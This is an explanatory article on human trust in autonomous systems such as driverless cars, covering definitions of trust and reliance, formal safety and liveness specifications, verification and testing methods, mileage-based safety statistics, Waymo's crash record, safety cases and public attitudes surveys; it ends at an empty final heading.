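# Human trust in autonomous systems and how to specify for it

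## What do trust, reliance and specification mean?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions with little or no human supervision. Examples include driverless cars, drones, rehabilitation robots and software that interprets medical scans. People who ride in these systems, work beside them or take their advice must decide how far to let them act, usually without being able to check how they work inside. Psychologists study this decision as a matter of trust. Engineers write down what a system must and must not do, then look for evidence that it complies.

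*Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* (Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues, 2021) describes a problem where the two efforts overlap. People will trust a robot to react safely only if it obviously does so. The robot therefore has to be both safe and perceived as safe, which may take a considerable safety margin. The group argued that such requirements go beyond what engineers usually specify and will need new formal languages to express them. The passage is part of a list of open research questions and reports no experiment. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022), a roadmap from a British research programme, repeated the point nearly unchanged and deliberately put off the formal work until researchers better understand what to specify. Both groups also asked how far a robot should trust its user, for instance a tired one who shares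 the controls. That question concerns the robot's estimates of a person, not anyone's attitude.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance an act

Most definitions of trust in use come from two papers. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which is about colleagues and managers, defines trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of ...", in the expectation that the other will do something important to the trusting party, whether or not the trusting party can monitor or control the other. Being vulnerable means having something to lose, which makes trust different from prediction. If a boss punishes everyone who brings him bad news, his staff can predict what he will do, but that doesn't make them willing to bring him bad news.

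Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), applied the idea to machines. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a person or an automatic system, "will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. They deliberately call trust an attitude rather than a willingness. Their account follows the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, for whom beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude in this sequence, and reliance is the behaviour of letting the system act or accepting its output. A researcher who defined trust as behaviour would mistake the effects of other influences, such as workload or the operator's confidence in her own skill, for trust.

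The two accounts are closer than their wording suggests, because Mayer and colleagues also distinguish trust from the act of relying. In their model, a person compares her trust with the risk she perceives in the situation and takes the risk only if her trust is greater. She can therefore rely on a system on a clear day but not in fog, even if her trust in it hasn't changed.

Trustworthiness, by contrast, consists of the properties of a system, and of those who run it, that justify trusting it. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes actual from perceived trustworthiness, a distinction that much of the literature blurs. The two can differ because people form impressions from limited cues, some of them irrelevant. Trustworthiness, trust and reliance often occur together, but each can occur without the others.

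People can rely on someone or something they do not trust. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who works with a colleague he does not trust, because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any harm done. This looks like trust to an observer, but the employee sees little risk. People can also rely on someone they do not trust because they have no alternative. There is weaker evidence that people rely on machines without trusting them. Everett and colleagues cite a cross-cultural study, still a preprint, whose participants said they trusted artificial moral advisers less than human ones but revised their own judgements about equally after advice from either. The participants may still have trusted the artificial advisers to some degree, and they had little at stake when revising an opinion in a survey.

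People can also trust a system without relying on it. Lee and See describe operators who trust an automatic controller and intend to use it but have no time to engage it, or who find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Measuring trust by how often these operators switch the controller on would underestimate it.

Trust is dangerous when its object does not deserve it. The automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, and the crew did not intervene while the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Lee and See count this among the failures of trust. An outsider can observe only reliance in such a case, and Lee and See infer, plausibly, that the crew failed to act because they trusted the system.

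### When trust matches the machine

More trust is not always better, because people can trust a system too much or too little. Lee and See plot the user's trust against the system's capability. They call trust calibrated when it falls on the diagonal, where it matches what the system can do. Trust above the diagonal is overtrust, which can lead people to rely on automation where it fails. Trust below it is undertrust (Lee and See call it distrust), which can lead people to reject useful help, as some paper-mill operators did when they rejected automatic controllers. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023), a survey of 96 publications, gives the everyday examples of someone who relies on a navigation system in a situation it clearly can't handle and someone who wrongly ignores an autopilot's warning.

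A single point on that graph doesn't show how trust varies, so Lee and See add two more measures. Resolution is how much trust changes when the system's capability changes. If resolution is poor, a system could get much worse and its user's trust would hardly change. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function (one mode of the autopilot rather than the aircraft's automation as a whole) or to a particular moment. A driver whose trust reflects only a car's average performance may be well calibrated over a year but miscalibrated on most days, trusting the car too much in snow and too little in sunshine.

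Lee and See also label the capability axis of their graph "trustworthiness", which is imprecise. The difference between capability and trustworthiness matters little for an autopilot, but it matters more for the systems that Everett and colleagues have in mind, which can be both highly capable and deceptive. Calibrated trust usually means trust that matches what a system can do in the situation at hand. Whether the people who run the system deserve trust is a separate question, and a user can judge one correctly but not the other.

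Lee and See sort the information a user needs for well-calibrated trust into three bases. Performance is what the automation does, its record of reliability and ability. Process is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers made it, and whether the user is using it as they intended. For example, a driver may have used a lane-keeping system for months without it ever drifting (performance). She knows that a camera follows the painted lines (process), and that the maker intended the system for motorways and not for village streets (purpose). On the first snowy morning, her experience is a poor guide because she has never used the system in snow, but she can expect trouble at once because she knows the camera follows lines that snow can hide.

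People can also form trust on these bases without any record to go on. Lee and See describe an experiment by Muir and Moray in which operators who had read what the automation was for began with high trust in its purpose. Lee and See argue that trust based on only one of these tends to be fragile, although much of the research they cite for this concerns relationships between people.

### Can anyone trust a machine?

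The analogy with human trust is hardest to apply to purpose. Mayer and colleagues name three qualities that make a person trustworthy, which are ability, integrity (keeping to principles the other person finds acceptable) and benevolence (wanting to do the other person good). Lee and See match these to performance, process and purpose respectively. But a lane-keeping system doesn't want to do anyone good. Lee and See concede that automation has no intentions, but argue that it embodies those of its designers.

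Some philosophers argue that people can rely on a machine, as they rely on a chair, but cannot trust it. As Everett and colleagues report the argument, real trust is a relationship between persons. It requires a trusted party who can act from goodwill or respond to a moral commitment, and no machine can do either. On this view, talk of trusting a program is a mistake, which one critic calls "conceptual nonsense", and possibly a harmful one. Wischnewski and colleagues give the usual test for telling trust from reliance: when a chair collapses, its owner may be hurt and angry but does not feel betrayed.

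(The word "reliance" shifts its meaning in this argument. Philosophers use it for an attitude, that of counting on something without expecting goodwill from it. Lee and See use it for behaviour.)

The reply is that people still treat machines as objects of trust, and psychology has to describe what people do. Everett and colleagues cite another preprint in which participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". A philosopher could answer that ordinary speech is loose, but an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, which Lee and See recount, is harder to dismiss. Participants ran a semi-automatic pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some believed they were handing it to an automatic controller and others to a fellow operator, but the same controller ran the pump in both conditions. When participants believed their partner was human,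 their decision to delegate depended partly on how they thought others saw them. This was not so with the machine, where the decision was more closely tied to how far they trusted their partner. The attitude therefore differs somewhat from trust between people, as the philosophers would expect, but a science of reliance has reason enough to keep the concept because it helps to explain who hands over control.

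Even Mayer and colleagues' account of trust leaves room for trust in machines. They say that a farmer who takes a risk on the rain does not trust the weather, because there is no other party to whom he makes himself vulnerable. They require a party "perceived to act and react with volition", and a user may perceive volition in a machine that has none. A machine that acts on its own falls somewhere between a colleague and the rain, and it takes empirical study to find out where a given user places it.

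From here on, trust means the attitude that Lee and See define, which people can have toward a machine. This does not imply that the machine has goodwill or could betray anyone. Reliance means a person's behavior.

### Specifications, and where the user falls outside them

A specification is a definite description of what a system must and must not do, which engineers use to build or check the system. A requirement is one condition within it that can be checked by test, proof or inspection. Kress-Gazit and colleagues give the example of a car that must never exceed the speed limit and must always keep a safe distance from other cars. Rules written for people seldom take that form. Abeywickrama and colleagues discuss Rule 163 of the UK Highway Code, which tells an overtaking driver to "move back to the left as soon as you can" without cutting in. Learners spend much of their training on what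 such phrases mean in special cases, and a program needs those meanings spelled out.

Computer scientists divide such requirements into two kinds. A safety property holds if something bad never happens. For example, an aircraft's control system must never be in take-off mode and landing mode at the same time. A liveness property holds if something good eventually happens, such as the aircraft reaching cruise altitude. A safety property need not involve danger. First-come-first-served is a safety property because it requires that nobody ever jumps the queue.

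A useful system needs both kinds. Kress-Gazit and colleagues point out that the safest way to join a motorway is to wait until no other vehicle is near. On a busy road, a car that followed this policy might never join. The newsletter Computer Things claims that a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property. That is slightly too strong, since a safety property can also require continual change, but it is true of most prohibitions an engineer would write.

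Leslie Lamport introduced the distinction in 1977, and Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made it exact. They model a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states; a run that stops repeats its last state for ever. A property P is a set of such sequences, and a program has the property if every run it can produce lies in P. Write α for a finite opening stretch of a run and β for an infinite continuation. The definitions are then:

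- P is a safety property if every run outside P has some opening stretch α such that αβ lies outside P for every β. The damage happens at an identifiable point, and nothing afterwards can repair it.
- P is a liveness property if every α has at least one β such that αβ lies in P. However badly things have gone, the good thing can still happen.

Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. "The aircraft eventually reaches cruise altitude" is a liveness property, but "the aircraft reaches cruise altitude within twenty minutes" is a safety property, because an observer can identify a violation once the twenty minutes are up.

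Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property, in this sense, is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. To prove this for a property P, let Q be the smallest safety property that contains P, and let L contain every run except those that are in Q but not in P. The runs in both Q and L are then exactly those in P. L must also be a liveness property. If some opening stretch had no continuation in L, all its continuations would be in Q but not in P. Removing them from Q would leave a smaller safety property that still contained P, which is impossible because Q is the smallest.

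A condition on a user's trust is neither safety nor liveness, nor a combination of them. This does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem covers only sets of runs, and a run records only the states that the engineer has chosen to model. Suppose two passengers take the same trip in the same car, and one is at ease while the other is terrified. The car's run is identical in both cases, so no set of such runs can pick out the trips on which the passenger trusts the car. "The passenger trusts the car to the right degree" is therefore not a property of the car's program.

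Trust is harder to specify than other things outside the machine, such as the positions and speeds of other cars, which driving specifications routinely include. Sensors can measure a car's position, but nothing on board measures a person's attitude directly. People also base their trust partly on things the machine does not control, such as reputation, gossip and their own general readiness to trust. Everett and colleagues conclude that engineers cannot program trust, though they may be able to program a system that is objectively safe and reliable.

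Formal methods usually treat the user's behaviour as an assumption. In assume-guarantee reasoning, engineers prove that a system behaves correctly provided its inputs meet stated assumptions, and in human-robot interaction the person supplies the input. This approach doesn't suit a trust condition, which requires the proof to establish something about the person's state of mind. An engineer could add that state of mind to the model and write "trust never exceeds capability" as a safety property, but the proof would be only as good as the model's account of how a person's trust rises and falls.

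## What does it take to show that an autonomous system is safe?

Whether a driverless car is safe depends on how often it will hurt someone, but showing that it is safe requires evidence that a competent outsider can check. A car may be safe on its first day on the road, before any outsider has grounds to say so, and a car with a serious fault may pass every test its makers thought of. The evidence comes partly from analysing the system before release and partly from watching what it does afterwards.

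### Four ways to check a system against its specification

Kress-Gazit and colleagues list four technical ways to show that a system is safe, from the most exhaustive to the least. The more exhaustive ones need more computation and a simpler model of the system. A single requirement can illustrate the differences, for example that a driverless car in America never passes a stopped school bus with its stop arm out.

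**Synthesis** produces the system from the specification. Engineers write the requirement in a formal language, often a temporal logic (a logic with operators such as "always" and "eventually"), and add a model of the car and its surroundings. A program then searches for a controller that meets the requirement in every situation the model allows. If the search succeeds, the controller is correct by construction. But the model has to be coarse for the search to finish. It might divide the road into a few dozen cells and assume that the car always detects an extended stop arm, when a real camera can miss one behind a lorry. And if the specification contains only safety properties, the resulting controller may just keep the car parked.

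**Formal verification** tries to prove that every possible behaviour of a model of an existing design meets the specification. A model checker explores every state the design can reach, while a theorem prover derives the requirement from axioms. If the proof fails, a model checker can return a counterexample, such as a run in which the arm swings out while the car is already pulling round the bus. Counterexamples are useful even to people who doubt the model, because they can try them on the real car. A proof is less useful to them, because it applies to the real car only if the software matches the design and other road users behave in ways the model allows.

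**Runtime monitoring** checks the requirement while the car is driving. A monitor has to cover only the current run, not every possible one, and it can shut the system down or switch it to a safe mode. It shows only that the car has met the requirement so far. A monitor that waits until the car has passed the bus is too late, so it's better to monitor an earlier sign, such as whether the car can still brake in time. A monitor that uses the same camera as the car will miss the same stop arm. The system also needs a safe mode to switch to, and stopping is safer in a car park than in the fast lane of a motorway. No monitor can detect a violation of a liveness property that has no deadline.

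**Testing** can examine the whole system at its full complexity, but it shows only that the system behaved acceptably in the cases tried. Any claim about other cases is an inference from that sample. Engineers therefore measure coverage, which is how much of the relevant variety their tests have reached. Simulation makes it easier to test many different situations but adds assumptions of its own. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a traffic simulator and uses it to test the planning module of Autoware Universe, a driving program, over about 6,000 episodes. The planner received perfect information about traffic lights and surrounding objects, so the test covered its decisions but not the program's perception. It crashed 4.16 times per thousand miles, which the paper puts at about 2,000 times the human rate. The high rate could be due to a poor planner or unrealistic simulated traffic, and telling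 which would require the planner's crash rate on real roads.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues conclude that engineers need to combine techniques, since they cannot rely on any one alone. All four are also limited because they check the system against a specification, and nobody can write one that covers everything a physical machine might do.

### How many miles are enough?

The obvious alternative is to let the car drive and count the crashes. Suppose that p is the chance of a failure in any one mile and that the miles are independent. The chance of driving n miles without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, n must be so large that a car with a rate of exactly p would have had at most a 5% chance of getting that far:

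(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small.

In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this to deaths. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no worse than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

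The result means that a car right at the limit would pass one time in twenty, not that a car which passes has a 95% chance of being safe. A much safer car can also fail. One that was five times as safe as the average driver would still be expected to cause 0.6 deaths over 275 million miles, so it would have about a 45% chance of causing at least one death and failing the test. The calculation also treats all miles as alike, although 275 million miles in Phoenix sunshine would be little evidence of how safely a car drives in snow.

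Showing that a car is better than human drivers takes far more driving. The test now has to separate two rates that may lie close together, and the distance needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between them. Write H for the human rate and λ for the car's true rate. Kalra and Paddock's formula is

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

where 1.645 sets the confidence at 95% and 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. If the car's death rate is 20% below the human one, n comes to about 11 billion miles, or 518 years for the same fleet of 100. Without the second number the answer falls to 5 billion miles, but the test would then miss the improvement half the time. For a 5% improvement the distance is 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock regard even these figures as optimistic because they treat the human rate as known and fixed. It fell from 1.73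 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars got better, so a driverless car that beats today's drivers may not beat those of ten years' time.

Safety is easier to show for injuries than for deaths because injuries are about seventy times as common. Driving 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that a system matches the human rate, and about 161 million miles would be enough to detect a 20% improvement. Road evidence can therefore show how a system compares with human drivers on injuries years before it can do so on deaths.

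*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list, objects that the calculation ignores everything about the car except its mileage. Its writer, who also co-wrote a reanalysis of Kalra and Paddock's problem, argues that nobody would develop a car without abundant precautions, so it is more realistic to ask how much driving adds to the confidence people had beforehand. The answer depends heavily on that earlier confidence. Suppose a car is either sound, causing 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, or flawed, causing 5. After 50 million miles without a death, an assessor who began 90% sure that the car was sound would be about 99% sure, while one who began 50% sure would be only about 90% sure.

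Software updates weaken the evidence from either method, because the past miles were driven by an earlier version. An update that rewrites the driving software arguably resets the count to zero, while one that changes the colour of a menu leaves nearly all the old miles valid. Most updates fall in between, and the simple formula can't show how many miles to keep. The assessor can at least limit her confidence. If she thinks there is a 2% chance that the update introduced a serious flaw, she cannot be more than 98% sure of the new version on the day of release, however far the old one drove. Later work has reportedly refined the reasoning to allow for changes in the car or its use, but strong claims remain hard to prove.

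### Waymo's record

The largest body of road evidence comes from Waymo, a driverless taxi company. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with a human benchmark built from police reports and mileage records for the same areas. The benchmark covers passenger vehicles on the same kinds of road, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. Both figures include every crash a vehicle is involved in, regardless of fault.

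| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The top row looks the most impressive, but its figures imply only about three serious crashes, compared with the roughly 58 that the benchmark predicts. If we treat the benchmark as exact, the usual 95% interval around three events puts the reduction between 85% and 99%, which is still large.

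Waymo produces these figures itself, but its method has passed peer review in a study of fewer miles. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) analysed 56.7 million miles driven up to January 2025 and found significantly lower rates for all three outcomes. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96% less frequent (95% interval 87% to 99%).

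In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, published an outside check of Waymo's crash record. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Researchers used the crash reports to select only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher.

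The IIHS analysis is independent, but it relies on data that companies supply. They must file crash reports under an order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. The mileage data comes from Waymo, which publishes it voluntarily. Other companies don't publish theirs, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, while the IIHS found 35% fewer crashes of the kind people report. Both can be right, since they count different crashes over different periods. But Waymo's percentages also depend heavily on the human benchmark. Its own injury rate is similar in San Francisco (0.67 per million miles) and Phoenix (0.56), whereas the benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. The injury benchmark also includes an upward correction, because people fail to report about 32% of injury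 crashes to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would fall from 82% to about 74%.

Critics can object that many of the cars are empty and so have no occupants to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint on crashes of automated driving systems from several companies, found that 52% of the driverless crashes involved an unoccupied vehicle. Among crashes serious enough to compare, 28% of the driverless ones injured someone, against 66% of the human ones. The driverless figure rose to 44% when only occupied cars were counted, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and that airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside. The airbag point is stronger, because the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large as the reduction in injuries. Jang's figures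 cover how severe crashes are but not how often they happen.

Another complaint is that the average for human drivers includes drunk and distracted ones, so beating it is a low standard. Waymo answers that it measures the effect on roads as they are, and that nobody records how many miles sober and attentive people drive. It also cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars of recent model years. That is a higher standard, though the comparison group was limited to newer cars rather than better drivers.

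Waymo also pools data from all its software versions, so the objection about updates applies to its record. The company says that splitting the data would leave too few crashes in each part to test, that recent miles dominate the total, and that it evaluates each new version separately before release. The first two points are fair, but they only support using the pooled record as good evidence about the service over several years. It is weaker evidence about a newly released version.

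Some drivers complain that the cars stop without warning and cause others to hit them. Waymo's totals include such crashes because they count crashes regardless of fault. Among the common crash types, Waymo's advantage is smallest in front-to-rear collisions, with 88 injury crashes against a benchmark of 169. Jang found that in the more severe rear-end crashes, automated cars struck another vehicle about 0.12 times as often as they were struck, compared with a ratio of 1 for human drivers. He warns that abrupt braking could produce part of this difference. He also found that the written accounts, which operators supply, tend to favour the operator. In 26 crashes, the recorded contact points showed that the automated car struck the other vehicle, but a language model reading the accounts classified it as the striking car in only 7. Wording matters less for Waymo's totals, which rely mostly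 on coded entries for injuries and airbags.

Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to test for a difference in deaths, so it does not report them separately. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026) counted three fatal collisions involving Waymo cars by late August 2026, none considered Waymo's fault. In two, human drivers ran into the back of an empty Waymo, and in the third, a human driver hit a pedestrian, whose body was thrown against a Waymo.

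At the national rate Kalra and Paddock used, one would expect about three deaths in 271 million miles, but comparing that figure with Waymo's three fatal crashes is too crude to show whether Waymo is safer than human drivers. The national rate spreads each death over the miles of every vehicle on the road, while Waymo's count includes every fatal crash involving its cars. The national rate also includes freeways and rural roads, where Waymo has driven little. Even on a fair benchmark, three events would fit a fleet much safer than human drivers or one somewhat worse. Because the failure count is no longer zero, the multiplier of 3 in the formula rises to about 7.8, so showing a death rate below 1.09 per 100 million miles would now take about 710 million miles.

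Waymo points to indirect evidence from simulations in which its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Together with the fall in serious injuries, these results make fewer deaths likely, but they don't show how many fewer.

### Joining the evidence into a safety case

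Proofs, tests and crash statistics each support a different claim, and somebody has to argue that together they are enough. A safety case is that argument, written down with its evidence, for one stated use of the system. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that the American safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, requires the developer to make a safety case and an independent assessor to examine it. The standard doesn't set a maximum crash rate or prescribe a particular technology.

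A very small safety case for a driverless taxi might look like this:

- **Claim:** the taxi is acceptably safe to carry passengers in this city without a driver.
  - **Claim 1:** the developer has found the hazards that matter. *Evidence:* a hazard analysis, local accident records, an outside review.
  - **Claim 2:** the taxi never passes a school bus with its stop arm out.
    - **Claim 2a:** if the taxi detects the stop arm, it stops. *Evidence:* a formal proof about the planner.
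    - **Claim 2b:** the taxi detects the stop arm reliably enough. *Evidence:* tests in rain, in darkness and with the bus partly hidden.
  - **Claim 3:** the operator will notice and correct failures after launch. *Evidence:* runtime monitors, incident reports, trials of the reporting process.

(A real one would have a branch like Claim 2 for every hazard.)

The tree makes the assumptions visible. The proof in 2a assumes that detection works, and 2b states that assumption as a claim with its own evidence. A reviewer can then challenge a specific point in the argument, for instance by asking whether anyone tested a bus at the top of a hill. Waymo describes its own safety case in similar terms. Before it releases a version, the company breaks down the possible hazards, sets acceptance criteria and assesses the evidence. Afterwards, it uses the crash record to check that process.

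Much depends on Claim 1, because a hazard that nobody thought of has no branch, and nothing shows that the branch is missing. Crash records help little in finding such hazards, as the school bus case shows. Waymo's taxis drove past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin, and the company recalled its software in late 2025. Its recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* (2026), so the fault would not have appeared in any table of injuries. The fix also needed evidence that it worked. NHTSA opened an inquiry into this in November 2026 because most of the incidents had occurred after the date of the remedy, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

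Confirmation bias is harder for outsiders to see. The people who write a safety case usually work for the developer and set out to show that the system is safe, so they look for evidence that supports the claim and stop when they have enough. If a test fails, they take that as a reason to adjust the test. In a well-known example, the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and all fourteen people aboard died, although a safety case for the type had recently been completed. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the safety case had missed the key dangers, and that those involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. A partial remedy is to have someone argue that the system is unsafe, and to record what evidence would defeat each claim.

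A good safety case shows regulators and engineers what a developer claims and where the claim is weakest. Regulators may also use one when deciding whether to approve a vehicle. Most passengers cannot use a safety case, because they would need access to documents that companies seldom publish in full and enough knowledge of statistics and software engineering to judge whether a proof about a planner applies to the streets where they ride. Even with public crash data, IIHS researchers had to spend a long time cleaning the data before they could compare it with human driving. Someone deciding whether to get into the car has to rely on a headline percentage, the word of a company or an official, and whatever she can see the car do.

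## Why can a system with a good safety record feel unsafe?

Most Americans say they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car. When Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February, 43% said they would be "not at all comfortable" and 28% "not too comfortable". Only 7% chose "extremely" or "very comfortable". Comfort is a loose measure of perceived safety, since some people may just like having a driver to talk to. In May, YouGov asked 1,112 US citizens directly which was currently safer to ride in (*Driverless Cars*, 2026), and 65% chose a car driven by an average person, while 7% chose a driverless car. Yet Waymo's crash record suggests that driverless cars are safer when it comes to injuries, at least in the cities where it operates.

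### What riders and non-riders say

Pew Research Center found that 40% of people who had ridden in a driverless car would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of people who had not. This doesn't establish that riding reduces fear, because the riders chose to ride, and people who were already comfortable were presumably more likely to do so.

For this self-selection to explain the whole gap, people already comfortable with the cars must have been about nine times as likely as others to take a ride. In Pew's figures, riders are 5% of adults, comfortable riders are about 2% of adults, and comfortable non-riders are nearly 5%. So about 30% of comfortable people have ridden, compared with about 3% of everyone else.

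Batur and Pendyala, in *America meets the self-driving car*, surveyed 8,567 US adults in February and March 2026. Of those who had ridden in a self-driving car, 72% would be comfortable riding alone, against 21% of the rest. Batur and Pendyala write that experience shapes attitudes, but a survey taken at one moment cannot separate that from attitudes shaping experience. Riders also differed from non-riders in age and education. In the survey, 12.8% of people aged 25 to 44 had ridden, against 1.1% of those over 65, and people with graduate degrees were nearly six times as likely to have ridden as those with some college education. Younger, richer and better educated people were also more comfortable with the cars, as were men. Riding probably does account for part of the gap in comfort, but to measure how much, researchers would have to question people before and after a ride, or hand out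 rides by lottery.

In a 2026 survey by Cox Automotive, an American company that serves car dealers, 83% of riders said that riding had improved their perception of autonomous vehicles, according to Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds*. This is somewhat better evidence because it compares riders' opinions with their own earlier ones, but people remember their old opinions badly, and those who expected to hate the ride never took it. Of those who had never ridden, 61% were uncomfortable without a human driver, and 64% wanted the car to be "significantly safer" than a human driver.

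The Cox figures call for some caution. Neither Marketplace nor Scripps News gives the number of people surveyed, and 18% told Cox they had used a robotaxi, while only 5% told Pew they had ridden in a driverless car. Some people may be counting cars with driver assistance. In Britain, Moran (2026) reports in *I have been in a driverless car… probably!* that 11.5% of 1,000 residents said they had been in a self-driving vehicle, but only 6% actually had.

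Opinion also varies between countries. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found that Britons were the most wary of riding in one, with 73% uneasy. Ipsos (2026) asked people in 31 countries whether they would feel safe in a self-driving car and found them evenly split, with 36% on each side. In the Asia-Pacific region, 45% would feel safe. It is hard to attribute these differences to crash records, because few people have read them.

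### Control and dread

A passenger in a driverless car cannot steer or brake. Horswill and McKenna (1999), in *The Effect of Perceived Control on Risk Taking*, tested whether a sense of control alone changes how much risk people accept. They showed people filmed traffic scenes and told some to imagine driving and others to imagine being passengers. Those who imagined driving accepted more risk, although nobody could affect the film.

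Lack of control can't be the whole explanation, because a passenger in an ordinary taxi has no control either. In the YouGov poll, 81% said they would feel very or somewhat safe as a passenger in a car driven by a person, but only 29% in a driverless one. A taxi passenger can at least shout a warning to the driver, and she knows that he doesn't want to die in a crash either. Still, three in four of Batur and Pendyala's respondents wanted to be able to take manual control if something went wrong, and those who had ridden in a driverless car were no different from the rest.

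Psychologists who study risk have found that people also fear some dangers more than their death tolls would suggest. Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, to rate thirty activities and technologies on nine qualities. These included whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, how well science understands it and whether it inspires dread. The ratings largely reduced to two dimensions, roughly how new and poorly understood a risk is and how terrible its consequences are. These dimensions helped predict how much risk participants would accept for a given benefit.

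In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein reported that members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of thirty activities and technologies, even though they estimated that it killed the fewest people in a typical year. They were also thinking about what could happen in a bad year, and perhaps about who had agreed to run the risk. The study didn't include driverless cars, but they would probably score high for newness and lack of control.

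### A higher standard for machines

*How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) measured how much safer people want self-driving vehicles to be than human-driven ones. The researchers asked 499 people whether the traffic risks in different scenarios were acceptable. Some participants read about self-driving vehicles and others about human-driven ones. For each kind of vehicle, the researchers fitted a curve relating the share of people who accepted a risk to the logarithm of its frequency. They could then compare the levels of risk that the same share of people accepted for each kind of vehicle.

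Self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be tolerated as widely. Their risk had to be about a hundredth of the estimated traffic risk at the time to be broadly acceptable, which the researchers took to mean acceptable to half of the respondents.

*How safe is safe enough? Psychological mechanisms underlying extreme safety demands for self-driving cars* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three studies with 4,566 participants and points to two known biases as reasons for these demands. One is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a program even when it does better than a person. The other is the better-than-average effect, in which most people think they drive better than most others. Someone who believes this sees little benefit in a car that is 20% safer than the average driver, because she thinks she is already safer than that. The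 researchers tried to weaken both biases and found it difficult.

The YouGov poll suggests that the better-than-average effect is currently the weaker of the two among Americans. 72% thought "a car driven by you" would be safer than a driverless car, compared with 65% when the driver was an average person, so most people who doubt the driverless car doubt it even in comparison with an average driver.

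### How much should one crash count?

Machine crashes weigh more with people partly because they get more news coverage. A single crash by a driverless car can be news for weeks, while fatal crashes by human drivers happen every day and seldom make national news. People also tend to judge a crash more severe when the vehicle is self-driving, as Liu, Du and Xu (2019) found in *Machines versus humans*. In their five experiments, 1,267 participants read about a crash involving either a self-driving or a human-driven vehicle. The difference appeared whether someone was injured or killed, and even when another road user had caused the crash. The researchers attribute it to the worse feelings people already have about self-driving vehicles, which colour their view of the crash.

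It makes sense to take one machine failure more seriously than one human failure. If a man drives past a stopped school bus, we learn little about other drivers. If a driverless taxi does it, every taxi running the same software would probably do the same in the same situation, so one incident can reveal a fault in the whole fleet. But this doesn't justify all of the reaction that Liu, Du and Xu found. Their participants thought a crash was worse when a self-driving vehicle was involved, even if another driver had caused it. At least that part of the reaction looks like a bias, because such a crash reveals much less about the software.

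### Are the demands unreasonable?

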